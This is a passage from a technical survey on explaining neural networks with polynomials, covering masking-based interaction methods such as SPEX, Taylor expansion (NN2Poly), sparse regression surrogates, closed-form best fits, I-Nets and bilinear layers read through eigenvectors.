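At order 1, *Faith-Shap* gives the Shapley values. For "not good" the formula is −0.85x1 + 0.15x2, which matches the model's output when both words or neither are present but is off by 0.65 when only one is. Its R² over the four versions of the text is 0.28, whereas the best unweighted linear formula reaches 0.64. The gap is far larger on long texts. For reviews of more than a thousand words, Kang and colleagues report an R² of 0.59 for linear formulas fitted by LIME and −17 for SHAP, which is far worse than always guessing the average. They point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the outputs for masked versions.

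Interaction indices extend Shapley values to pairs and larger sets. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write them as weighted sums of Möbius coefficients. For example, the Shapley interaction index of a pair is the pair's own coefficient plus half of each three-way coefficient that includes the pair, a third of each four-way one, and so on. These indices summarise a polynomial, and using them as its coefficients generally gives wrong outputs.

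Fitting every term up to a chosen order soon becomes impractical, since a hundred words have 166,751 terms up to order 3. SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. It works as follows:

1. Choose a group of 256 masks with a regular structure. Transforming their outputs gives 256 sums, each of which adds up many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one of them.
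2. Run the group again with certain words switched in every mask, from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its term contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of sign changes over several such runs identifies the term. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to transmit data over noisy lines, determines which words to switch, so 21 to 56 versions of the group are enough.
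3. Subtract the terms found so far from the sums, which may leave other large coefficients on their own, and repeat. The method uses three different groups, because two terms that fall into the same sum in one group may separate in another.

Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients for the search because each one averages over many outputs, so small irregularities tend to cancel. A Möbius coefficient of order 5 instead adds and subtracts 32 individual outputs, which accumulates their irregularities. After the search, they can convert the polynomial to 0/1 coding.

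In their main experiments, SPEX needed 21,504 runs for texts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000. (With fewer than 15 words, it would be cheaper to try every mask.) These are the results for film reviews, measured on 10,000 new random masks per review:

| Words in the review | Terms found (average) | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
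| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Interactions clearly improve the fit at every text length, but the formula approximates the network less accurately as the text gets longer. On two question-answering tasks, the R² of SPEX was between 0.48 and 0.87. Fitting all pairs or triples of inputs, where feasible, was sometimes slightly more accurate than SPEX.

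Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold without losing fidelity. It fits boosted decision trees, a standard prediction technique, to the network's outputs on random masks. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which requires no further runs of the network, and keeps the largest. For an input with 64 parts, it used between 768 and 3,072 masks. About 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the longer formula.

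The trees work well because the shorter terms contained in a large term tend to be large too. When Butler and colleagues took the largest terms of 20 inputs and removed one word or patch from a term, the shorter term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. This resembles the heredity rule from the previous section. It may partly result from the coding, because a single three-word AND has eight equally large Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of the three words. The pattern helps the search either way, and the trees performed poorly in a simulation that lacked it, with ten five-way terms and no shorter ones.

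ProxySHAP, developed by Thies and colleagues, also uses trees, but it computes interaction indices and then estimates a correction for the difference between the trees and the network. It can handle thousands of inputs, and it had a lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets. This error measures the accuracy of the indices, so it is not comparable with the R² values above. The correction becomes unreliable for larger sets of inputs, and Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

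Some questions may not need interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off attention heads, components that pass information between word positions, to find the ones a model needs for arithmetic. A method without interactions did about as well after 300 runs as ProxySPEX did after 500. Those 500 runs were a tenth of what ProxySPEX usually uses, though it also had far fewer heads to search.

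### What it means for a word to be absent

The main objection to all these methods is that the polynomial depends on the mask. Suppose that the analyst replaces "not" with "very" and "good" with "bad" instead of using a placeholder, and that the network gives −0.9 for "very bad", 0.3 for "not bad", 0.9 for "very good" and, as before, −0.7 for "not good". The polynomial becomes

−0.9 + 1.2x1 + 1.8x2 − 2.8x1x2

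The coefficient of "not" changes from −0.2 to 1.2, although the network and the phrase are the same. Each polynomial fits its own set of masked inputs exactly, so the quality of fit is no reason to prefer one over the other.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the number of large terms depends on the replacement values, and say that how best to choose them is an open problem. They started from the average value of each input and used an algorithm to adjust it slightly to make the coefficients smaller overall. In a test on 20 samples from a dataset of television news, this left fewer large terms. But replacement values that leave fewer large terms don't necessarily represent absence better, and choosing them this way makes sparsity weaker evidence about the network.

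The masked inputs are also unlike the network's normal inputs. A random mask removes about half of the words. For a text of 1,000 words, nearly all random masks keep between 450 and 550, so the R² measures fidelity on texts missing about half their words and gives little information about small changes to the original. LIME gives more weight to lightly masked versions for this reason, but this makes its formula less global.

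One reply is that the question an explanation is meant to answer often determines the mask. If a system answers questions from a set of retrieved documents, and somebody wants to know how the answer would change without one of them, leaving that document out is the right comparison. Masking larger units also helps, because a text missing a sentence is usually still normal text, unlike one missing every other word.

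A second reply is to compare the terms with evidence that does not come from masking. In one of the question-answering datasets, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. The strongest interactions that SPEX found contained more of these sentences than the strongest interactions that the other tested methods found. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way term consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

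Analysts can also use the polynomial to choose an ordinary edit to the input. Kang and colleagues gave a small language model a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The puzzle's last sentence adds that pulling the lever might cause a strain, which is another reason not to pull it. The model answered correctly 11.8% of the time, and SPEX estimated that many words in that sentence had a negative effect on the correct answer. Deleting the sentence, which leaves a natural puzzle, raised the accuracy to 20.8%.

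## How a polynomial is derived from a trained network

With on-off inputs, the analyst's choice of mask determines the network's polynomial, because exactly one multilinear polynomial matches every masked output. A network of tanh or ReLU neurons with numerical inputs is generally not a polynomial, so any short polynomial differs from it at some inputs. The analyst has to decide which differences to accept, and Premise 4, that the polynomial stands for the network, depends on that decision.

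"The polynomial of a network" can mean three things. A Taylor polynomial matches the network's value and derivatives at one point. A best-fit polynomial has the smallest average error over a reference distribution. A translated polynomial is the output of a second network trained to turn the weights of other networks into formulas.

### Expanding around a point

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped activation function that rises from −1 to 1. Near zero it equals the Taylor series

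tanh(u) = u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − …

Take a neuron that computes tanh(0.5x1 + 0.5x2). Cutting the series after the third power and substituting the weighted sum for u gives

0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.042x1³ − 0.125x1²x2 − 0.125x1x2² − 0.042x2³

The neuron adds x1 and x2 and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, without multiplying the two inputs directly. The cross terms appear because the cube of a sum contains products of its parts. For the same reason, a neuron with ten inputs produces all 220 monomials of degree 3. A Taylor polynomial therefore starts out dense and becomes sparse only if the contributions of different neurons cancel or the analyst drops small coefficients.

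This neuron yields no x1x2 term because the series for tanh contains only odd powers. Adding a nonzero constant b inside the brackets, giving tanh(0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + b), introduces second-degree terms, including x1x2.

When the weighted sum is 1, the cubic gives 0.667 and the true value is 0.762. When it is 2, the cubic gives −0.667 and the true value is 0.964. Adding terms up to the seventh power improves the first result to 0.746 but worsens the second to −3.308. The series converges only for sums between −π/2 and π/2, or about ±1.57, and outside that range, adding terms makes the approximation worse.

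The method behind *nn2poly*, called NN2Poly, applies this expansion to a whole MLP:

1. Write the weighted sum of each neuron in the first hidden layer as a polynomial of degree 1.
2. Substitute it into the Taylor series of the activation function and collect like terms. Each neuron now has a polynomial for its output.
3. Add up these polynomials with the weights of the next layer. The result is a polynomial for each weighted sum in that layer.
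4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output.

Suppose that a second neuron applies tanh to the output of the first. The first neuron's polynomial contains −0.125x1²x2, which passes through the linear part of the second tanh unchanged. The cubic part also produces an x1²x2 term by multiplying two copies of 0.5x1 and one of 0.5x2. This can happen in three orders, so it contributes −⅓ × 3 × 0.125 = −0.125. Adding the two contributions gives a new x1²x2 coefficient of −0.25.

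Higher-degree terms can be built from smaller monomials in more ways. There are ten ways to build x1²x2x4, including x1² times x2x4 and x1 times x1x2x4. Morala and colleagues save work by listing these combinations once for each pattern of exponents, since x2x3²x5 breaks up in the same ways as x1²x2x4.

The polynomial's degree multiplies from layer to layer, so with third-order expansions and four hidden layers, the final polynomial has degree 3⁴ = 81. NN2Poly therefore discards every term above a chosen degree, usually 2 or 3, at each layer. This leaves the coefficients of the remaining terms unchanged, because multiplying monomials never lowers their degree, but it also means that those coefficients don't compensate for the discarded terms.

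### Constraining the network

The expansion is useful only if the weighted sums stay close to zero, and ordinary training does not keep them there. Morala and colleagues therefore scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and, during training, require the absolute values of each hidden neuron's weights, including the bias, to add up to 1. The weighted sum then stays between −1 and 1. Since tanh maps that range into itself, the same limit holds in the next layer. The neuron above, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, meets this constraint exactly, so for inputs between −1 and 1 its sum can reach 1 but not 2.

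The *nn2poly* package enforces a slightly looser version of this constraint. After each batch of training examples, it shrinks only the weight vectors whose total exceeds 1. The output layer of a regression network needs no constraint, because it has no activation function to expand. The package accepts tanh, the sigmoid and softplus (a smooth relative of ReLU), but not ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

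To show the effect of the constraint, Morala and colleagues generated 500 points from 4x1 − 3x2x3 with a little noise and trained two networks, one constrained and one unconstrained, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons. The polynomial of degree 3 closely matched the constrained network's predictions but not the unconstrained network's, because the unconstrained network's weighted sums spread out from layer to layer. They also trained ten constrained networks on the same data and averaged the coefficients. The two largest belonged to x2x3 and x1, the terms in the original formula, and the others were small.

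This is a good result for a simple function, but constrained networks learn more slowly. In one of the package's examples, the error hardly fell for the first 200 of 900 passes through the data. A larger simulation suggests that a polynomial can also match a network closely because the network has learned little, which makes it easy to approximate. Morala and colleagues trained networks with one to seven hidden layers on random quadratics in five variables. The polynomials matched the sigmoid and softplus networks even better than the tanh networks, but the sigmoid and softplus networks had largely failed to learn the data.

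The method also worked on two real datasets. The first, Boston Housing, has 506 records of house values in Boston's suburbs in the 1970s. Morala and colleagues trained ten constrained networks on it, and their scatter plot shows a close match between network and polynomial. The four largest average coefficients all belonged to single variables. The share of residents of "lower status", the crime rate and the distance to employment centres had negative coefficients, and the number of rooms had a positive one.

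The second dataset, Covertype, describes 581,012 plots of forest by 54 variables, and the task is to predict which of seven types of forest grows there. The method gives each type its own polynomial for the network's score. These are the results for three caps on the degree:

| Maximum degree | Terms per forest type | Agreement with the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.342% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.339% |
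| 3 | 29,260 | 95.311% |

Agreement fell at degree 3, and for some forest types the mean squared error in the score rose about tenfold. Morala and colleagues point out that the error of higher-order expansions grows faster outside the range where they are accurate. Raising the degree of a best-fit polynomial can't increase its error on the data used for the fit, because the extra coefficients can be set to zero.

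The first row shows that a linear formula reproduces almost every decision of a network with three hidden layers. This may be because forest types depend on the variables in a simple way, or because the constraint left the network almost linear. The accuracies support the second explanation. The constrained network was correct about 71.7% of the time. On the same dataset, Dubey and colleagues reached 72.5% with a linear classifier and 96.9% with an ordinary neural network. The two groups prepared the data separately, which could explain a difference of a point or two but is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between the constrained and ordinary networks. Morala and colleagues also observed that the weighted sums in a constrained network shrink towards zero in the deeper layers, and tanh is nearly linear near zero.

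NN2Poly explains the network it is given, but that network may be simpler than the one somebody would otherwise have used. The method is less helpful for an existing network with large weights.

### Expanding the whole network at once

One can also compute the derivatives of the whole network at a chosen input, rather than building polynomials layer by layer. Common deep learning software already does this. *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response* (2018), a study with applications in particle physics, expands the full network to second order at each input, which gives a local surrogate for every input rather than one formula for the network. The first-order coefficients describe single input variables, and the second-order ones describe pairs of variables and squares.

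Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, extend this to higher orders. They criticise the layer-by-layer composition in NN2Poly as extremely expensive, and instead work backwards from the output, as training algorithms do when they compute first derivatives. If y depends on z, and z on x, the second derivative follows from the chain rule:

d²y/dx² = (d²z/dx²)(dy/dz) + (dz/dx)²(d²y/dz²)

When there are several intermediate values, Xiao and colleagues' printed rule applies this formula to each one separately and adds the results. This omits interactions between them. For example, if z1 and z2 both equal x, and y = z1z2, then y = x² and its second derivative is 2, but the printed rule gives 0. The omission doesn't affect networks with one hidden layer, because the output is a sum over the neurons. In deeper networks, the neurons of one layer interact in the next, so it would be sensible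 to check the coefficients against derivatives computed with standard software.

A Taylor expansion at a point is of little use for ReLU networks. These networks are linear away from their kinks, so the expansion misses every interaction between inputs.

### Fitting to samples of the network's output

A best-fit polynomial spreads its error over a whole distribution of inputs. If x1 and x2 in the earlier neuron are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2, the weighted sum u has mean 0 and variance 1, and the best-fit cubic is about 0.788u − 0.061u³.

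| Weighted sum | tanh | Taylor cubic | Best-fit cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.386 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.667 | 1.090 |
| 3 | 0.995 | −6.000 | 0.726 |

The Taylor cubic is more accurate than the best-fit cubic near zero but much less accurate elsewhere. Over this distribution, the best-fit cubic has an R² of 0.986, while the Taylor cubic has an R² of −1.08, which is worse than predicting the mean. Their coefficients also differ. For example, the coefficient of x1 is 0.5 in the Taylor cubic and 0.39 in the best-fit cubic. Both are valid, because the Taylor cubic describes the neuron at a point and the best-fit cubic describes it over a distribution.

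The usual way to find a best fit is regression on the network's own outputs. *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) describes the general recipe for global surrogates, which is to run the black box on a set of inputs, train an interpretable model on the results instead of the true labels, and report the R² between the two. For a sparse polynomial, the steps are:

1. Draw inputs from the reference distribution and run the network on them.
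2. Calculate every candidate monomial at every input. Ten variables and a maximum degree of 3 give 286 columns, counting the constant.
3. Fit the coefficients with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.
4. Refit the surviving terms without the penalty.
5. Calculate R² on new inputs from the same distribution.

The standard penalty in step 3 is the lasso, which minimises

(sum of squared errors) + μ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

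*Sparse Regression for Discovery of Constitutive Models from Oscillatory Shear Measurements* (2024) explains that the fit approaches ordinary least squares as μ goes to zero, while a very large μ sets all coefficients to zero. At intermediate values of μ, some coefficients are exactly zero and the rest are too small.

Suppose a network computes 4x1 − 3x2x3 + 0.1x4, and its inputs are independent and standard normal. The columns x1, x2x3 and x4 are then uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. Suppose also that the lasso uses the mean squared error instead of the sum, with μ = 0.4. Raising the coefficient of x4 from zero by a small amount δ lowers the error by about 2 × 0.1 × δ but adds 0.4δ to the penalty, so the coefficient stays at zero. The other two coefficients stop 0.2 short of their true values, because moving any closer would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the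 error. The lasso therefore returns 3.8x1 − 2.8x2x3, and refitting those two terms without the penalty restores the coefficients to 4 and −3.

*BELLA* (2023), a method that explains black-box models with local linear formulas, uses the lasso only to select variables. It then refits the coefficients by least squares, because the lasso shrinks them toward zero and a reader would otherwise underestimate the effects.

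The analyst still has to choose μ, and with it the number of terms. *Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansion for Universal Stochastic Kriging* (2024) notes that least angle regression can trace the lasso's solutions efficiently. This method produces a sequence of formulas with more and more terms. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes a common way of choosing among them. At each step, the algorithm refits the current terms by least squares and estimates the error on points left out of the fit. After the last step, it selects the formula with the lowest estimated error. For an explanation, the analyst may prefer a shorter formula with a slightly higher error.

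Correlated monomials can still cause the wrong terms to be selected, as they did for Turlach. The orthogonal polynomials described earlier reduce this problem if the inputs are independent. *Surrogate modeling for uncertainty quantification in nonlinear dynamics* (2025) selects among these polynomials with least angle regression, then computes the coefficients by least squares.

A trained network always returns the same output for the same input, so the data used to fit the polynomial contain no noise, unlike the data in most regression problems. The analyst can also collect as many points as the computer allows. The method needs no access to the weights and works for any architecture. Its main limit is the number of candidate monomials, which is manageable for ten inputs but not for hundreds.

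### A sampled fit that failed

More data and a higher degree don't guarantee a good fit. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) applied sampled regression to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For every token (a word or part of one), each of these layers uses 3,072 hidden neurons to turn 768 numbers into 768 others.

Balogh first fitted the best linear function to a layer and subtracted it, leaving only the nonlinear part of the output. He then reduced the 768 inputs to the 50 directions in which they vary most, fitted polynomials of degrees 2 through 7 on 70% of the data, and tested them on the remaining 30%. On the tokens with the largest nonlinear part, no polynomial had an R² above 0.06 for layer 9 or above 0.26 for layer 11. For layer 9, raising the degree made the result worse, which is a sign of overfitting. Dividing the tokens into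 clusters and fitting a separate cubic to each did not help, as the best cluster had an R² of 0.021.

These R² figures measure how well a polynomial fits what remained of the layer's output after the linear part was removed, and only on the most nonlinear tenth of the tokens. The tests of higher degrees are also weaker than they seem, because a full polynomial of degree 7 in 50 variables has about 264 million terms. That is far more than the number of tokens, so no regression on these data could have determined all the coefficients. A quadratic in 50 variables has only 1,326 terms, which makes its failure more informative. Even so, the nonlinear part may depend on directions outside the 50 that Balogh kept, although he reports similar results with 10, 20 and 100.

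He found one exception. For tokens that mark a paragraph boundary, a cubic reached an R² of 0.45 in layer 11, and replacing the layer with the cubic left the model's predictions about as good as before. Such a replacement is a useful second test of a surrogate. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits linear surrogates for MLP layers to activations collected from the running model, then replaces a layer with its surrogate and measures how well the whole model predicts text.

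### A best fit without samples

For some networks, one can calculate the best-fit polynomial directly from the weights. Belrose and Rigg do this for networks with one hidden layer whose inputs have a normal distribution. The network then has the form

f(x) = W2 φ(W1x + b1) + b2

where φ is the activation function, W1 and W2 are tables of weights, and b1 and b2 are the biases.

For any function and any distribution, the best linear approximation has the coefficients

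β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x))

and its constant makes the average outputs equal. The difficulty is usually in calculating the second covariance, which is why people resort to samples. Normal inputs make it easy. Each hidden neuron's weighted sum y is a sum of normal variables and therefore normal too, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(y), xj) = Cov(y, xj) × (average of φ′(y))

The activation function therefore scales the link between the neuron and the input by its average slope. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the neuron is active. That probability follows from the mean and variance of y.

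When these pieces go into the formula for β, the covariance of the inputs cancels. The coefficient of xj becomes a sum over the hidden neurons:

βj = Σ (weight from xj to the neuron) × (neuron's average slope) × (weight from the neuron to the output)

For normal inputs, the best linear coefficient of xj equals the network's average slope in xj, which was recommended in an earlier section as a safe summary of a variable's effect. In the tanh example, the average slope of tanh is 0.606, so the best linear formula is 0.303x1 + 0.303x2, with an R² of 0.93.

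A quadratic requires averages of the form E[φ(y)xjxk]. Belrose and Rigg split each input into a part that follows y and a remainder that is independent of it:

xj = αj + βjy + εj

Here βj is the slope from regressing xj on y, not the coefficient above. Multiplying out and averaging leaves

E[φ(y)xjxk] = βjβk E[φ(y)y²] + (αjβk + αkβj) E[φ(y)y] + (αjαk + Cov(εj, εk)) E[φ(y)]

(The paper's printed version multiplies αjαk by the covariance where it should add the two.) Each average on the right involves only the variable y, so a standard formula or a quick numerical calculation is enough to compute it. The same approach works for higher degrees and for mixtures of normal distributions.

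However, the calculation soon becomes too large. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and an exact solution needs their covariance matrix, which has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the highest that is feasible for large networks, but they could not compute even the exact quadratic for their own test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They first calculated the quadratic for independent standard normal inputs, which makes the matrix diagonal, and then improved it by gradient descent on samples. They expect the result to be very close to the exact answer because the error has only one minimum.

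### What the quadratic captured

The network in this test had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The reference distribution was a mixture of ten normal distributions, one per digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. On this distribution, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output.

This figure is high partly because of ReLU and normal inputs. For a single ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is normal with mean zero, a linear formula has an R² of 0.73 and a quadratic has an R² of 0.97. The figure for a whole network can be higher or lower, depending on how the neurons' errors combine. The network's quadratic is also far from sparse. It has 308,505 possible coefficients for each of the ten digits, which is too many to read term by term, and Belrose and Rigg summarise it by its eigenvectors, a technique the next section explains.

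Belrose and Rigg also used the approximations to follow the network during training. For the first few hundred steps, both the linear and the quadratic formula explained more and more of the variance, which suggests that the network was becoming simpler. They had not expected this trend, and it disappeared when they measured the difference between the predicted probabilities instead. The share of variance that the linear formula left unexplained began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the share that the quadratic left unexplained hardly changed. The network was becoming more nonlinear, but in a way that a quadratic could still describe. Following training this way requires only two R² values for each stage, so the formulas don't have to be readable.

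In their last test, Belrose and Rigg checked whether the network relies on the same features as the approximation. The linear formula gives a score to each of ten digits, so it depends on at most ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels. They ranked these sums, each a direction in pixel space, by their strength in the formula and removed them from the test images one by one. Removing four lowered the original ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. With all ten removed, the network did no better than chance, although a person could still recognise the digits.

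This test is stronger evidence for premise 4 than a high R², because it changes the input and measures how the network itself responds. It shows that the network's output depends on the directions in the linear formula. The evidence would be stronger with a control that removes ten other prominent directions, such as those in which the images vary most. The test does not check individual coefficients of the quadratic.

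### Translating the weights with a second network

Marton and colleagues call their second network an Interpretation Network, or I-Net. It takes all the weights and biases of the network to be explained and outputs a sparse polynomial. For a network with five inputs, the I-Net takes 176 numbers and returns a polynomial with five terms.

The output of Marton and colleagues' I-Net has two parts. One gives the coefficients, and the other selects a monomial for each term by assigning a probability to every monomial on a numbered list. With ten variables, ten terms and a maximum degree of 3, that makes 10 coefficients and 10 choices among 286 monomials. Outputting all 286 coefficients directly would produce a long formula with many small terms, because a network rarely outputs exactly zero.

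To train an I-Net, they generate random sparse polynomials, with coefficients between −1 and 1, and train a small network on data from each. They did this 45,000 times for each setting. The I-Net then learns to minimise

(1/N) Σ (mean absolute difference between network and polynomial)

where the sum runs over the N example networks, and 500 input points between 0 and 1 determine each difference. As for any surrogate, the comparison is with the example network and not with the polynomial that generated its data.

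Marton and colleagues compared I-Nets with symbolic regression on 100 new networks in each setting. Once trained, an I-Net took about 0.003 seconds to produce a formula, while symbolic regression took about 160 seconds per network. Symbolic regression was more accurate on average for 5 and 10 variables, and the difference was small for 15. The I-Net's errors also varied more, and for some networks its formulas were far off.

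The speed comparison leaves out the time needed to prepare the I-Net. If training one example network takes ten seconds, training 45,000 takes 125 hours, enough for about 2,800 runs of symbolic regression. An I-Net is therefore worth preparing only for somebody who has to explain thousands of similar networks or who needs each answer immediately. Marton and colleagues have the second case in mind, where networks keep learning from a stream of data and may change at any moment.

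Symbolic regression is also a slow method to compare against, because it searches formulas of any shape. A least-squares fit of all 816 monomials of degree up to 3 in 15 variables, on 5,000 points, should take about a second on an ordinary computer, and the lasso is not much slower. A comparison with sampled sparse regression would have been more informative about both speed and accuracy.

The accuracy results probably reflect the quality of the translation more than the limits of polynomials. Like the five-input network in the first section, every test network had learned from a random sparse cubic, so each should have had an accurate short cubic approximation. Yet for one ten-variable network, the I-Net's ten-term formula had a mean absolute error of 0.144, slightly more than the 0.137 of a two-term formula from symbolic regression.

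Part of the difficulty is probably that many sets of weights describe the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights changes the I-Net's input but not the network's output. 25 hidden neurons can be ordered in about 10²⁵ ways, and the I-Net has to learn to produce the same polynomial for all of them.

Marton and colleagues also tested networks trained on noisy data, with noise of up to 30% of the output's range, and found no significant change in accuracy. They conclude that I-Nets suit realistic data. But the noise was random and the underlying function was still a sparse cubic, so a network trained on enough points would mostly average the noise out. The test does not show how an I-Net handles a network that has learned something other than a polynomial, as most networks do in practice. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that sparse polynomials are poorly suited to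 highly nonlinear models such as image classifiers.

### Choosing a method

Best-fit polynomials take up two columns here, because fitting to samples and calculating from the weights have different requirements.

| | Taylor expansion (NN2Poly) | Regression on samples | Closed form | I-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, smooth activation functions and, for reliable results, control over training | Outputs at inputs of the analyst's choice | Weights of a network with one hidden layer, means and covariances of the inputs | Weights of a network with the same architecture as the examples |
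| Main cost | Combining terms at every neuron | Fitting all candidate monomials | Low for a linear formula, very high for a quadratic in hundreds of inputs | Tens of thousands of example networks, then almost nothing |
| Reference distribution | None | Any that the analyst can sample | Normal, or a mixture of normals | Fixed when the I-Net is trained |
| Typical failure | Large errors when weighted sums are far from zero | Wrong choice among correlated terms | Misleading if real inputs are far from normal | Poor formulas for some networks |

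For an existing network with about ten numerical inputs, regression on samples is the natural first choice. It needs the fewest assumptions about the network, and the analyst can choose a reference distribution that suits the question. A lack of training data rarely prevents regression, because anyone who has the weights can run the network on as many inputs as they like. This weakens one advantage that Marton and colleagues claim for I-Nets, that they need no training data and no queries. The analyst may still not know which inputs are realistic, but an I-Net doesn't solve this either, because its formulas are fitted to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

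A Taylor expansion is better for studying small changes around one input, and the closed form is better for comparing many versions of the same network without sampling noise. The methods can also be combined. Belrose and Rigg suggest that analysts whose inputs are not normally distributed start from the closed-form coefficients and adjust them using samples from the real distribution. An analyst could similarly keep the monomials an I-Net selects and refit their coefficients by least squares, which takes a fraction of a second and cannot raise the squared error on the sample.

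## Networks that are polynomials by construction

All the methods in the previous section leave some difference between the network and its polynomial. If the network is itself a polynomial, there is no difference, and premise 4 holds without any test of fidelity. The polynomial may still be too complicated for a person to read.

### Bilinear layers

An ordinary hidden neuron computes one weighted sum and applies an activation function to it. A neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the layer as

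g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where W and V are tables of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron with weights (1, 2) and (2, 1), for example, computes

(x1 + 2x2)(2x1 + x2) = 2x1² + 5x1x2 + 2x2²

In general, a neuron with weights w and v outputs the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs. We can write this sum as xᵀQx, where Q is a table with one row and one column per input, and the entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same product, we can replace the two matching entries with their average, which makes Q symmetric. In the example, Q has the rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2). Each output of the next layer is a weighted sum of the neurons, so it also has the form xᵀQx, where Q is now the weighted sum of the neurons' tables. Adding biases to each neuron's two weighted sums of the inputs adds linear terms and a constant to the formula.

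Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a layer common in current language models. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss (prediction error) of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the SwiGLU model. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters into a bilinear one by gradually removing the activation function from its SwiGLU layers. After training on 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with its activation functions intact.

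Only the MLP layers of these language models are polynomials, because attention still uses exponentials. But in an image classifier with a single bilinear layer, the whole map from pixels to scores is quadratic.

### Eigenvectors

A 784 × 784 table of a quadratic's coefficients is no easier to read than a list of them. Eigendecomposition rewrites the quadratic in a form that may be shorter.

An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q stretches or flips without turning. Multiplying the example's Q by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), which is the same direction 4.5 times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−0.5, 0.5). The factors 4.5 and −0.5 are the eigenvalues. A symmetric table with n rows always has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, then

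xᵀQx = λ1(v1·x)² + λ2(v2·x)² + … + λn(vn·x)²

where λi is an eigenvalue and vi·x is the weighted sum of the inputs with the entries of vi as weights. The example becomes

2.25(x1 + x2)² − 0.25(x1 − x2)²

This is the same function, but its two parts no longer interact, and the output clearly depends mostly on the sum of the inputs. Dropping the directions whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q for the number of directions kept.

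Eigenvectors, like coefficients, have the weakness that they change when an input's units change. Shifting the origin does not change the eigenvectors, because it affects only the linear terms and the constant.

### Few terms and few directions

The function (x1 + x2 + … + xn)² is easy to describe in words as the square of the sum of the inputs, but its expansion has n(n + 1)/2 terms. These are n squares with a coefficient of 1 and n(n − 1)/2 products with a coefficient of 2. An image of 784 pixels gives 307,720 terms. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, pruning the expansion to its best hundred terms keeps only 0.03% of the variance.

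The same function has a single eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. The entries of that eigenvector are all equal, so it appears as a uniformly grey square when displayed as an image.

Having few terms is therefore a different kind of simplicity from depending on few directions. Ten quadratic monomials involve at most twenty directions, but a single direction can produce hundreds of thousands of monomials. A method that looks only for sparse polynomials will miss functions that depend on few directions but have many terms.

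Directions are not always easier to read, though. The polynomial x1x2 + x3x4 has two terms but four directions:

¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)² + ¼(x3 + x4)² − ¼(x3 − x4)²

Two of the matrix's eigenvalues are ½ and two are −½, so its eigenvectors are not unique, and software may return ones that mix all four variables. Each eigenvector also contains one number per input. We can display these numbers as an image when the inputs are pixels, but with 784 unrelated spreadsheet columns we would have to read them as a long linear formula.

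### What the eigenvectors of image classifiers show

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each digit has its own matrix Q, and only a small fraction of each matrix's eigenvalues are large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right.

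*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ten pictures are far easier to take in than 307,720 coefficients. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

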